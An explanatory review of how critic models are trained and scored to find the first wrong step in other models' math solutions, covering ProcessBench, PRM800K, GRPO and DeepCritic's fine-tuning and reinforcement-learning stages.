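# Training critic models to judge the steps of other models' reasoning

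## What a critic model does and how it is trained and scored

A critic model is a language model that reads a problem and another model's written solution, checks the solution step by step, and reports the first wrong step, if there is one. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator. Researchers have built critics mostly for mathematics, where solutions divide easily into steps and experts can usually tell, with some effort, whether a step is correct. A good critic can help choose among many sampled solutions or give a generator the comments it needs to correct a mistake. Developers can also use the critic's verdicts as a reward when they train a generator further.

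### The task

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. The critic receives a problem P and a solution S = (s1, s2, …, sn), where each s is one step. For each step in order, it writes a critique c, which checks the step in prose and formulas, and then a judgement j, which is 1 if the step is correct and −1 if it is incorrect. At the first incorrect step, it stops and returns that step's index as its final verdict, a. If it finds no error, it returns −1 as the final verdict. The full output is the sequence (c1, j1, …, ck, jk, a), and the usual tests score only a.

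A scalar step scorer, which most papers call a process reward model, gives each step a number or a single-token mark and writes no explanation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes such scorers as discriminative, in contrast to generative models, which write out a verification before they judge. A scalar step scorer can still attempt the critic's task if the tester sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it as the model's answer.

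*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set for this task. One of its problems is to find an integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The generator first states that cosine repeats every 360°, then subtracts 360 to reach cos 208°. Both steps are correct. In the third step, it states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. The remaining steps follow from this error and give n = 28, but the right answer is 152. The solution is labeled 2 because the first error is in the third step and ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, whereas Yang and colleagues number theirs from 1.

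The fourth step of that solution states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. The identity is true but doesn't belong in a correct solution, so a grader could reasonably mark the step right or wrong. Cases like this are the main reason for stopping at the first error. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when x should be 3. The later algebra may be valid even though it uses the wrong number.

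*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) gives further reasons for ending step labels at the first error. The paper compares step labels with outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer or the whole solution is right. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for a flawed one the step labels add only the location of the first error, which keeps the comparison straightforward. The human grader's work also stays about the same, because without an answer key the grader has to find a mistake to show that a solution is wrong.

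Some researchers also label the steps after the first error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts mark every step, and counted any step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) deals with long reasoning in which a model goes back and corrects its own work. Under its rules, a step that builds on an error is incorrect, but a step that corrects the error or begins a new, error-free approach is correct. First-error labels don't record such recoveries, so a solution that errs at step 4 and recovers at step 6 gets the same label as one that errs at step 4 and never recovers. They are simpler to score, though, because a program only has to compare two integers.

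Which step counts as the first error depends partly on the labeling convention. The ProcessBench annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts, and missing justifications that affected the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier trained under a stricter rule. Its labels, which are grounded in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, mark the first step that lacks justification, even if that step is true. At three successive points in one training run, the verifier flagged a step earlier than the ProcessBench label on 158, then 236, then 379 solutions. Its developers suspect that most of its shortfall on ProcessBench comes from applying a stricter standard than the annotators did, though they have not tested this directly.

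### Why people want critics

Checking reasoning steps by hand is too slow for a training run that samples hundreds of thousands of solutions. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions from three leading models of 2025 to problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Annotating the 1,860 steps in these solutions took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or over 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution.

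Experts also find it harder to judge solutions to harder problems. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave each solution to three of them. If the three disagreed, they added a fourth and then a fifth. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. Among the remaining flawed solutions, the first three annotators had agreed on 66.7% of those to grade-school problems, but on only 47.8% of those in the most difficult set. Even with reference solutions, annotators hesitated when they were unsure of the correct approach.

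*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how human evaluation costs more as reasoning grows longer, and how evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find errors on tasks near or beyond expert difficulty.

A program can easily check a final answer, but this check misses wrong reasoning that happens to reach a right answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, using a method that fails on nearly every other fraction. Language models also reach correct answers through wrong steps. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those in the two olympiad-level sets. The solutions came from twelve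 open Qwen and Llama models that are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. But the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the comparison, so it is unlikely that a single model produced the pattern.

This matters for training as well as testing, because rewarding a generator only for correct final answers also rewards any faulty reasoning that happened to reach them. A proof may not even have a final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore trained a verifier for mathematical proofs and used it to improve a proof-writing model where final-answer rewards could not.

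### PRM800K and its human labels

Much of the research on critics uses PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. After filtering, it holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. To join the main phase, prospective labellers had to label 30 screening questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Labellers could see the correct final answer to each problem but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method.

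The labellers marked each step as one of three things: positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral mark in two ways, so its meaning is not entirely clear. In their main text, it signals ambiguity and covers steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. In their account of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but, unlike a positive step, makes no progress towards the solution. A careful critic might want to flag some of the steps that are neutral under the first description.

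Later work has mostly used two classes, grouping neutral steps with correct ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues did this for DeepCritic, as did Zheng and colleagues for a scorer they trained to accompany ProcessBench. Lightman and colleagues tried counting neutral steps as positive and as negative when using a scalar step scorer to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. When they multiplied the step scores, they solved 78.2% of the test problems with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative. When they used the lowest step score instead, they solved 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively. The choice evidently made little difference there, but a few ambiguous labels could matter more to a critic, which has to name the first bad step rather than pick a good solution.

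PRM800K is also a deliberately unrepresentative sample. For most of the collection, the researchers showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best scorer so far, because such solutions must contain a mistake the scorer had missed. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct. Training a critic on the raw data would therefore expose it to far more flawed solutions than sound ones.

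The labels all cover mathematics, but some evidence suggests that what a model learns from them carries over to other subjects. Lightman and colleagues tested their scorer on recent Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, it picked a correct one for 86.7% of the physics questions and 80.0% of the chemistry questions, compared with 77.8% and 68.9% for a scorer trained on outcome labels. There were only 45 physics questions and 60 chemistry questions, so each gap amounts to fewer than ten questions.

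### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Developers usually train a critic with one or both of two methods. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they give the model a problem P, a solution S and an example critique C, and adjust its parameters to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the critique more probable. This training minimises the average of −log P(C | P, S).

This kind of fine-tuning requires good critiques for the model to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning only requires a way to score the critiques the model writes itself, which can be done with step labels. DeepCritic first trains a critic on long synthetic critiques, then uses reinforcement learning, where a critique earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

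The reinforcement method there, and in much similar work, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with the second model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each output then receives an advantage, which measures how far it did better or worse than the group:

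advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a solution first goes wrong at step 4, and the critic writes eight critiques of it. Two give the verdict 4 and get a reward of 1. The other six give other verdicts and get 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433. Each right critique gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the right critiques and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. A right critique gets a larger advantage when fewer of the eight are right. If only one were right, its advantage would be about +2.65. If four were right, each of them would get +1 and each wrong one −1.

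If all eight critiques earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is about 10% when p is 0.25 and about 66% when p is 0.05. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight are wasted on Big-Math, a large set of problems with recorded success rates. These rates are for solving problems, and the rates for critiquing may differ, but solutions that the critic always or never judges correctly probably waste computation too. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed ones.

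GRPO in this form gives every token of a critique the same advantage, so a critique that checks each line carefully earns the same credit as one that guesses the right index. If a critique reasons well for three steps and then slips, training makes all of its tokens less likely. Naming step 5 when the error is at step 4 earns no more than reporting no error. A critic that always answers −1 (no error) gets the full reward on every sound solution. The method's success must therefore depend a good deal on the mix of flawed and sound solutions in the training data, and on whether the labels are right. Inferring labels by sampling continuations of a solution, instead of asking people, introduces its own errors.

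### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench has become a standard test of this ability. Zheng and colleagues took problems from the public datasets GSM8K (grade-school level), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level). The models that wrote the solutions split them into paragraphs of very uneven length, so the researchers had one language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide them all again into steps of comparable size, and removed any solution whose final answer changed in the process. They then chose roughly equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Many solutions with right answers turned out to contain a wrong step, so the finished sets have more flawed solutions than sound ones, and the imbalance grows with the difficulty of the problems.

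| Set | Solutions | Flawed | Sound | Plain accuracy of a critic that always answers −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 207 | 193 | 48.3% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 594 | 406 | 40.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 661 | 339 | 33.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 759 | 241 | 24.1% |

The last column shows why plain accuracy would be a poor measure. A critic that never finds an error would get nearly half of the GSM8K set right. ProcessBench instead computes two accuracies. On flawed solutions the critic must name the exact step where the first error occurs, and on sound solutions it must return −1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

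score = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on sound) ÷ (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on sound)

Papers call this score F1, which can be misleading because F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Researchers average the scores on the four sets to get an overall result.

The same formula works on any collection that has both flawed and sound solutions. Yang and colleagues applied it in the DeepCritic experiments to the test portion of PRM800K, which has 2,078 flawed solutions and 586 sound ones. Before any training as a critic, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, was right on 15.2% of the flawed solutions and 81.7% of the sound ones. Its score is 2 × 15.2 × 81.7 ÷ (15.2 + 81.7) = 25.6, while the ordinary average of the two figures is about 48.

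The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a critic that does well on only one kind of solution still scores low. Perfect accuracy on sound solutions would have raised the model's score only to 26.4, while ten more percentage points on flawed solutions would have raised it to 38.5. A critic that always answers −1 scores zero because it gets no flawed solution right.

The harmonic mean penalizes both critics that miss errors and critics that reject sound solutions. On the GSM8K set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every sound solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for a score of 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite fault on the MATH set, where it located 41.9% of the errors but accepted only 2.7% of the sound solutions, for a score of 5.1. Pandit and colleagues report both the ordinary average and the harmonic mean on their own benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct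 averaged 49.4 at finding the first error, but its harmonic mean was 2.5, so one of its two accuracies must have been close to 1%. They attribute such results to weak verifiers that mark nearly every step correct.

A single score cannot show whether a critic tends to miss errors or raise false alarms. A critic that was right on 25.6% of flawed solutions and 25.6% of sound ones would score 25.6, the same as the untrained Qwen model, while raising false alarms on about three quarters of sound solutions. Accuracy on flawed solutions also does not distinguish a critic that found no error from one that found an error but placed it a step too late, even though the late placement might still help a generator revise its work.

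## Learning from long synthetic critiques, then from the position of the first error

Yang and colleagues blame the low scores of untrained critics such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on how these models write critiques. In the examples they examined, the critic tended to restate the step, repeat its calculation and approve it. A critic that follows the generator's reasoning is likely to miss the same errors. Even when it reports an error, such a comment does little to help the generator repair the solution.

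DeepCritic is based on the view that a small model should learn from examples how to examine a step carefully before it learns by trial and error to find mistakes. The examples are long critiques that check a step in more than one way and sometimes reverse their first judgement.

### A shallow critique and a deliberate one

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a competition problem that asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The generator calls the integers x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6, and correctly gives their sum as 4x + 12. In step 2, it sets 4x + 12 = y² and rewrites this as 4x = (y − 2)(y + 2) − 8. It concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4.

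The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct copies out step 2 and approves it in two sentences. It calls the equation and the divisibility claim correct, but checks neither.

The fully trained critic writes several paragraphs. It confirms the algebra and then examines the divisibility claim separately. Since y² is a multiple of 4, y must be even, so the critic writes y = 2k and obtains x = k² − 3. It concludes that any large enough k gives an integer x, so y only has to be even and the generator's condition is too strong. After what it presents as a further check, it names step 2 as the first wrong step, as Yang and colleagues do.

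However, the generator's claim is true. The problem requires x to be even, and k² − 3 is even only when k is odd. So y = 2k is twice an odd number, and y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. For example, the least sum is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where y = 6 and y − 2 and y + 2 are 4 and 8. A strict grader could still fault step 2 because the generator does not explain why the claim follows. The trained critic raises a different, mistaken objection, and its further check only repeats the substitution y = 2k. The shallow critique happens to be right about the claim, though it gives no argument.

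One example can't show how often this happens, but a reader who took the critique's length or its agreement with the label as a sign of sound reasoning would be misled here.

### Writing the training critiques

Yang and colleagues built the fine-tuning data from a small set of PRM800K solutions with human step labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many parameters as the model they wanted to train, wrote the critiques. They prompted it to critique one step at a time because current models often wrote very little about each step when asked to critique a whole solution at once.

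With each prompt, the larger model received the problem and the entire solution but had to judge only one step. It had to compare that step with the problem and the earlier steps, verify any arithmetic, and write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It also had to accept irrelevant transitions as correct if they left out nothing critical. For a flawed solution, the critiques stopped at the first step the human labellers had marked wrong.

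Many of these initial critiques just followed the step's logic and repeated its calculations, and they were not very accurate on wrong steps. Yang and colleagues therefore showed the larger model its own initial critique and asked for a follow-up. The model could re-examine the step by another method or look for flaws in the initial critique, but it had to end with its own verdict on the step.

A third prompt contained instructions for merging the initial critique and the follow-up into one text, and two handwritten examples for the model to imitate. The model had to include pauses and reflective phrases and avoid mentioning an "original critique", so that the result would read as if a critic had written it in one go. The trained critic probably learned from these merged texts to write that it will "further validate" a step, as it does with the even integers.

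Yang and colleagues kept a solution only if the follow-up verdict agreed with the human label on every step up to the point where the critiques stopped. They then joined the merged critiques in order and added the final verdict. This produced about 4,500 complete critiques. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these for three passes, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

The kept data break down as follows:

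| Human label of the step | Initial verdict right | Initial verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22,968 | 738 | 23,706 |
| Incorrect | 3,535 | 565 | 4,100 |

Each critique of a flawed solution ends at the first error, so every flawed solution contributes exactly one incorrect step. About 4,100 of the roughly 4,500 solutions must therefore have been flawed, and the small model was trained on very few critiques that reach the end of a solution and approve it.

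### Reflection and selection

In 565 of the 4,100 kept critiques of incorrect steps (13.8%), the larger model first approved the step, then gave the right verdict in its follow-up. Yang and colleagues conclude that some critiques benefit from the follow-up, and argue that training on these cases teaches a critic to reflect and correct itself.

The figure is hard to interpret because of how they chose the follow-ups. For each step, they sampled 16 follow-ups and picked one at random from those whose verdict matched the human label. If none matched, they discarded the whole solution. Every follow-up in the final data therefore has the right verdict, however often the larger model was wrong. The 565 cases are the initial mistakes that remained after this filtering, so they do not measure how reliably the model corrects itself.

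Repeated sampling can produce many correct verdicts with little reflection. Suppose that, after wrongly approving a step, the larger model had only a 10% chance of giving the right verdict in any one follow-up. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of 16 was right would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With a 20% chance per attempt, it would be 97%. The follow-up prompt may well have improved the critiques, since it encouraged the model to try another method. Measuring that effect would require sampling 16 new initial critiques of the same steps and counting how many gave the right verdict. Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison, or how many of the 16 follow-ups usually agreed with the label.

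The filter also cannot check the argument that leads to a verdict. Each step has only two possible verdicts, so a critique can easily reach the right one for a bad reason and remain in the training data.

Still, a selected example may be good to learn from. It shows a mistake, its correction and the changed verdict, however many attempts the larger model needed to produce it. Some evidence from another task suggests that the pattern of reasoning can matter more than its correctness. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on examples that included checking results and abandoning failed approaches. After reinforcement learning, the model did as well when all of these examples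 had ended in wrong answers as when they had been correct. This result comes from puzzle-solving, and a critic trained on faulty objections could behave differently because its task is to find faults.

Reversals were also rare in the DeepCritic data. The follow-up reversed the initial verdict on 1,303 of the 27,806 steps (4.7%) and confirmed it on the rest. At most about 29% of the critiques included a reversal, and fewer if some included more than one. The small model was therefore trained mostly on examples of checking a step twice and reaching the same conclusion. The reversals did go in both directions, with 738 correcting a false alarm and 565 correcting a mistaken approval.

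### Rewarding the position of the first error

After fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues trained the critic further with GRPO, rewarding it only when its final verdict matched the label exactly. They gave no separate reward for its judgements on individual steps. They ran this training on two different datasets, producing two critics.

One set contains 40,700 solutions from PRM800K with human labels. The other, intended for cases where human annotation is too expensive, contains 14,200 solutions with rollout labels. The researchers built it from grade-school, competition and olympiad problems in NuminaMath-CoT, a large public collection. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers discarded problems that the models always or never solved.

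They then cut each remaining solution off after every step in turn, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complete it N times from that point. Let r(t) be the share of completions after step t that reach the right final answer. The labelling rule is:

- If the solution's final answer is wrong, the first error is at step k when r(t) is above one half for every step before k, and r(t) = 0 for step k and every later step.
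- If the final answer is right, the solution gets the label −1 when r(t) is above one half for every intermediate step.
- Otherwise, the solution is discarded.

For example, a five-step solution with a wrong answer might have eight completions per step. If the numbers of successful completions are 8, 7, 0, 0 and 0, the label is 3. If they are 8, 3, 0, 0 and 0, the solution gets no label, because step 2 leads to success too rarely to count as correct but too often to count as the error. It also gets no label if they are 8, 7, 0, 1 and 0, because one completion from step 4 succeeded.

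The rule therefore keeps solutions whose chance of success drops sharply at one point and never recovers. Discarding many of the ambiguous cases should make the labels cleaner, but it also leaves the critic with fewer training examples of gradual or recoverable mistakes. The labels still depend on whether one particular model can finish the solution.

Both sets used the same training settings. For each solution, the critic wrote eight critiques of up to 8,192 tokens, and each update used 128 solutions. Training made two passes over the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with no penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Because computing power limited the length of a critique, Yang and colleagues left out solutions whose number of steps fell outside a certain range. A few critiques mixed languages early on, but this became less common as training continued.

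### What each stage added

Yang and colleagues tested the critics on six sets: the four in ProcessBench, the test portion of PRM800K, and a part of MR-GSM8K with 725 flawed and 693 sound solutions to grade-school problems. Each critic wrote one critique per solution. As in ProcessBench, the score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. The table's first column of figures averages this score over the six sets, and the other columns average the two accuracies.

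| Model | Score | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained as a critic | 34.1 | 21.9% | 83.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 54.1 | 40.6% | 82.3% |
| After further training on rollout labels | 63.5 | 53.4% | 78.5% |
| After further training on human labels | 67.1 | 56.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 54.6 | 39.9% | 92.6% |
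| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 44.5% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 50.3% | 87.2% |

Fine-tuning raised the average score by 20 points, which put the small model almost level with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that had written its training critiques. Reinforcement learning added another 9.4 points with rollout labels or 13 points with human labels, and either way the small model then scored well above Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The critic trained on human labels beat every other model in the comparison on five of the six sets. On MR-GSM8K it scored 77.3, just below DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 77.9. GPT-4o and the other models it beat date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the critic compares with current systems.

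Nearly all of the improvement comes from flawed solutions. On average, the share of errors that the critic located rose from about a fifth to more than half, while its accuracy on sound solutions fell slightly. The change on sound solutions differed between easy and hard problems. In the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the critic trained on human labels accepted 94.3% of sound solutions, compared with 82.4% for the untrained model. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it accepted 71.0%, down from 80.9%, and the critic trained on rollout labels accepted 64.3%. Training thus made the critic more likely to object to sound solutions of olympiad problems, where a person would find it hardest to tell that the objection was mistaken.

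The 3.6-point gap between human and rollout labels mixes the effect of label quality with other differences between the two training sets. The human-labelled set is nearly three times as large, so with the same batch size and two passes over the data, its critic also received nearly three times as many updates. The problems and the models that wrote the solutions differ too. Both critics started from the same fine-tuned model, whose training critiques had been filtered using human labels. The rollout version therefore shows that a critic can improve without further human labels, though its starting model relied on several thousand hand-labelled solutions.

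In June 2025, Yang and colleagues released two stronger critics on the project's GitHub page. They used the same reinforcement learning data but added a penalty for drifting from a reference model and a term based on entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. They also doubled the number of critiques per solution to 16 and let the model sample from its full range of tokens. The average score rose from 63.5 to 64.4 with rollout labels and from 67.1 to 69.1 with human labels.

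The larger groups may have helped by giving GRPO more groups with both correct and incorrect judgments to learn from. For a critic with a 5% chance of judging a solution correctly, going from eight critiques per group to 16 cuts the share of unanimous groups from about 66% to about 44%. But all four settings changed together, so the results don't isolate the effect of group size. Not every score improved. With human labels, the ProcessBench GSM8K score rose from 74.0 to 80.0, while the Omni-MATH score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. With rollout labels, the scores fell by 3.3 points on OlympiadBench and 2.3 on Omni-MATH.

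### Voting, filtering and repair

A critic can also write several critiques of the same solution and return its most frequent verdict. Yang and colleagues report that with eight critiques, the score of the original DeepCritic model trained on human labels rose from 67.1 to 70.5. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained more, going from 63.4 to 69.9, which cut DeepCritic's lead from 3.7 points to 0.6, and each model led on three of the six sets. Voting raised the untrained Qwen model only from 34.1 to 37.2, far below what the trained critic scored without voting.

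Yang and colleagues also used critics to filter a generator's answers. They sampled several solutions to each problem, removed those in which the critic found an error, and took the most common final answer among the rest. If the critic rejected every solution, they took the most common answer among all of them. They tested this with Qwen2.5 generators of 7 and 72 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a harder American competition. In most settings, filtering with DeepCritic improved on ordinary voting by more than filtering with the other critics did. Filtering with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes made the results worse, because a weak critic removes correct solutions along with incorrect ones.

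In the repair experiment, the generator wrote one solution per problem. If the critic judged a solution wrong, the generator received the critique and tried to correct it. The table gives the percentage of problems with a correct final answer.

| Generator and test | Before repair | With the untrained 7B critic | With DeepCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH500 | 74.0 | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| 72B, MATH500 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
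| 7B, AIME 2024–2025 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 72B, AIME 2024–2025 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 15.0 |

On MATH500, DeepCritic's comments led the 7B generator to correct 23 wrong answers and change 7 right answers to wrong ones. For the 72B generator, the counts were 35 and 10. The AIME exams contain only 60 problems in total, so the gains there amount to three more right answers for the 7B generator and two for the 72B one.

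Yang and colleagues take the 72B result as a sign that a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The result is encouraging, but the experiment gives that idea only limited support. Under the step-by-step format the prompt required, the 72B generator solved only 15 more MATH500 problems than the 7B one before repair, so the two models performed similarly on this test. The 7B critic had also learned from critiques the 72B model wrote, so some of its feedback may have come from the 72B model.

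Yang and colleagues credit the improvement to more detailed feedback. The untrained critic's comments lowered both MATH500 results, but it differs from DeepCritic in how many errors it finds as well as in how it explains them, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of detail. A generator told only which step was wrong might have done nearly as well. They did not test this, or simply ask the generator to try again. Critiques from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised the MATH500 results to 80.0 and 83.4, but Yang and colleagues report these results separately because the critiques often gave the correct answer.

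### Whether the critic needs examples first

Fine-tuning improved the critic's scores, and reinforcement learning then improved them further. Yang and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it is unclear whether the critic needed fine-tuning first. They also did not fine-tune a model on the initial critiques alone, which leaves the contribution of the follow-ups unknown.

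There is a good practical reason to expect starting with examples to help. The untrained model was right on 15.2% of the flawed PRM800K solutions, and the fine-tuned one on 35.0%. If every solution were equally likely to be judged correctly, about 27% of the untrained model's groups of eight critiques would be entirely wrong, and so wasted, compared with about 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Both figures would be higher in practice because some solutions are much harder to judge than others. But an untrained model that is right 15% of the time still gets some rewards, so direct reinforcement learning looks slow rather than impossible.

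In later work, *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed the same order, fine-tuning models on critiques from GPT-5 before starting reinforcement learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues collected 1,885 critiques and kept 1,339, discarding those with the wrong format or a wrong final judgement. They fine-tuned first because the starting models often failed to produce a critique in the required format and reasoned poorly. The formatting problem probably matters less for DeepCritic, which started from a model already trained to follow instructions, whereas Yang, Wang and colleagues mostly used base models, which have had little such training. Like DeepCritic's, their comparisons do not include a critic trained without the initial examples.

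The Countdown experiments offer more direct evidence that a model's starting habits can matter. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen already checked its results and backtracked before training, while Llama rarely did. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples padded with meaningless text of the same length did not help. The researchers explain that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in successful attempts.

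Their explanation supports the reasoning behind DeepCritic but also raises doubt about whether DeepCritic's starting model needed the examples. That model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, whose 3B model needed no such help with Countdown. But a model that checks its own sums in a puzzle may still approve another model's work too quickly, as the shallow critiques suggest. Repeating the DeepCritic experiment with a Llama model, with and without the first stage, would help show how much depends on the model family.

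DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained to imitate the long reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues gave it no training as a critic, yet it scored 63.4, more than nine points above the critic fine-tuned on 4,500 critiques. Practice in careful reasoning thus seems to help a model judge solutions, which fits the view that deliberation matters. The result also suggests that the training examples need not be critiques. Reinforcement learning can also lengthen critiques on its own. In *RefCritic* (2025), the average output of a Qwen-based critic grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500 during reinforcement learning.

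In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that critic models don't strictly need sample critiques to learn from. They used GRPO and rollout labels to train a 7B Qwen2.5 model to reason about one step at a time and then judge it, with no critiques to copy. Before that, they had fine-tuned the model only to divide its own solutions into sensible steps. It averaged 61.9 on the four ProcessBench sets, the same as DeepCritic trained on rollout labels. DeepCritic trained on human labels averaged about 66.

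The two rollout-trained critics reached the same score partly by coincidence, because their methods differ in more than the first stage. Xiong and colleagues rewarded a verdict on every step, balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect steps, and needed about two weeks on eight high-end processors to label the data. DeepCritic used 14,200 rollout-labelled solutions and a supply of ready-made critiques. Such critiques may therefore considerably reduce the labelling and trial and error required, but a small Qwen model can become a competent critic of mathematics without them.

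## Learning from filtered synthetic critiques alone

In DeepCritic, imitation was only the first stage of training, but other researchers train critics only by imitation. They have a capable model write many critiques, discard those that fail an automatic check, and fine-tune the critic on the rest. They think a critic trained on well-filtered critiques doesn't need reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning a critic on filtered synthetic critiques alone is practical. It needs no reward and no new critiques during training, so it tends to be stable, and developers can inspect all the data beforehand. It can also take very little compute. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM-14B, a critic with 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 critiques in an hour and a half on one A100 processor. They avoided reinforcement learning to keep the method simple.

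### What the critique writer receives

When a model writes critiques for training, developers can give it information that the trained critic will never have, such as a correct solution. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approved wrong steps when it saw only the problem and the solution to be judged. Their method, SCRIT, also gives the model a reference solution that reaches the right answer. The model first analyses the reference for key concepts and likely pitfalls, then critiques the other solution step by step and writes a correction. Tang and colleagues fine-tune the same model on these critiques without the reference in the input, so that it learns to find errors unaided.

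Tang and colleagues compared critiquing with a reference to two alternatives, using the same problems and solutions. In one, the model critiqued solutions without a reference. In the other, it inserted an error into a correct solution and then critiqued the result. Their score resembles the ProcessBench score, except that the critic must also correct the solution and may be one step off in locating the error. With 170,000 training examples, the critic trained with references scored 45.1 and the one trained without them scored 38.7, compared with 37.8 before training. Inserting errors gave unstable results, and they found that most of the inserted errors were simple arithmetic slips or confused variables.

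*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used inserted errors as one of several sources for its dataset, MathCritique-76k. Llama3-8B wrote solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and GPT-4o critiqued them. When a flawed solution came from ordinary sampling, GPT-4o received a correct reference solution. When a flawed solution branched off from a correct one at a known step, the prompt also said where the error probably began. When Llama3-8B had inserted a mistake, the prompt gave its exact location and a description.

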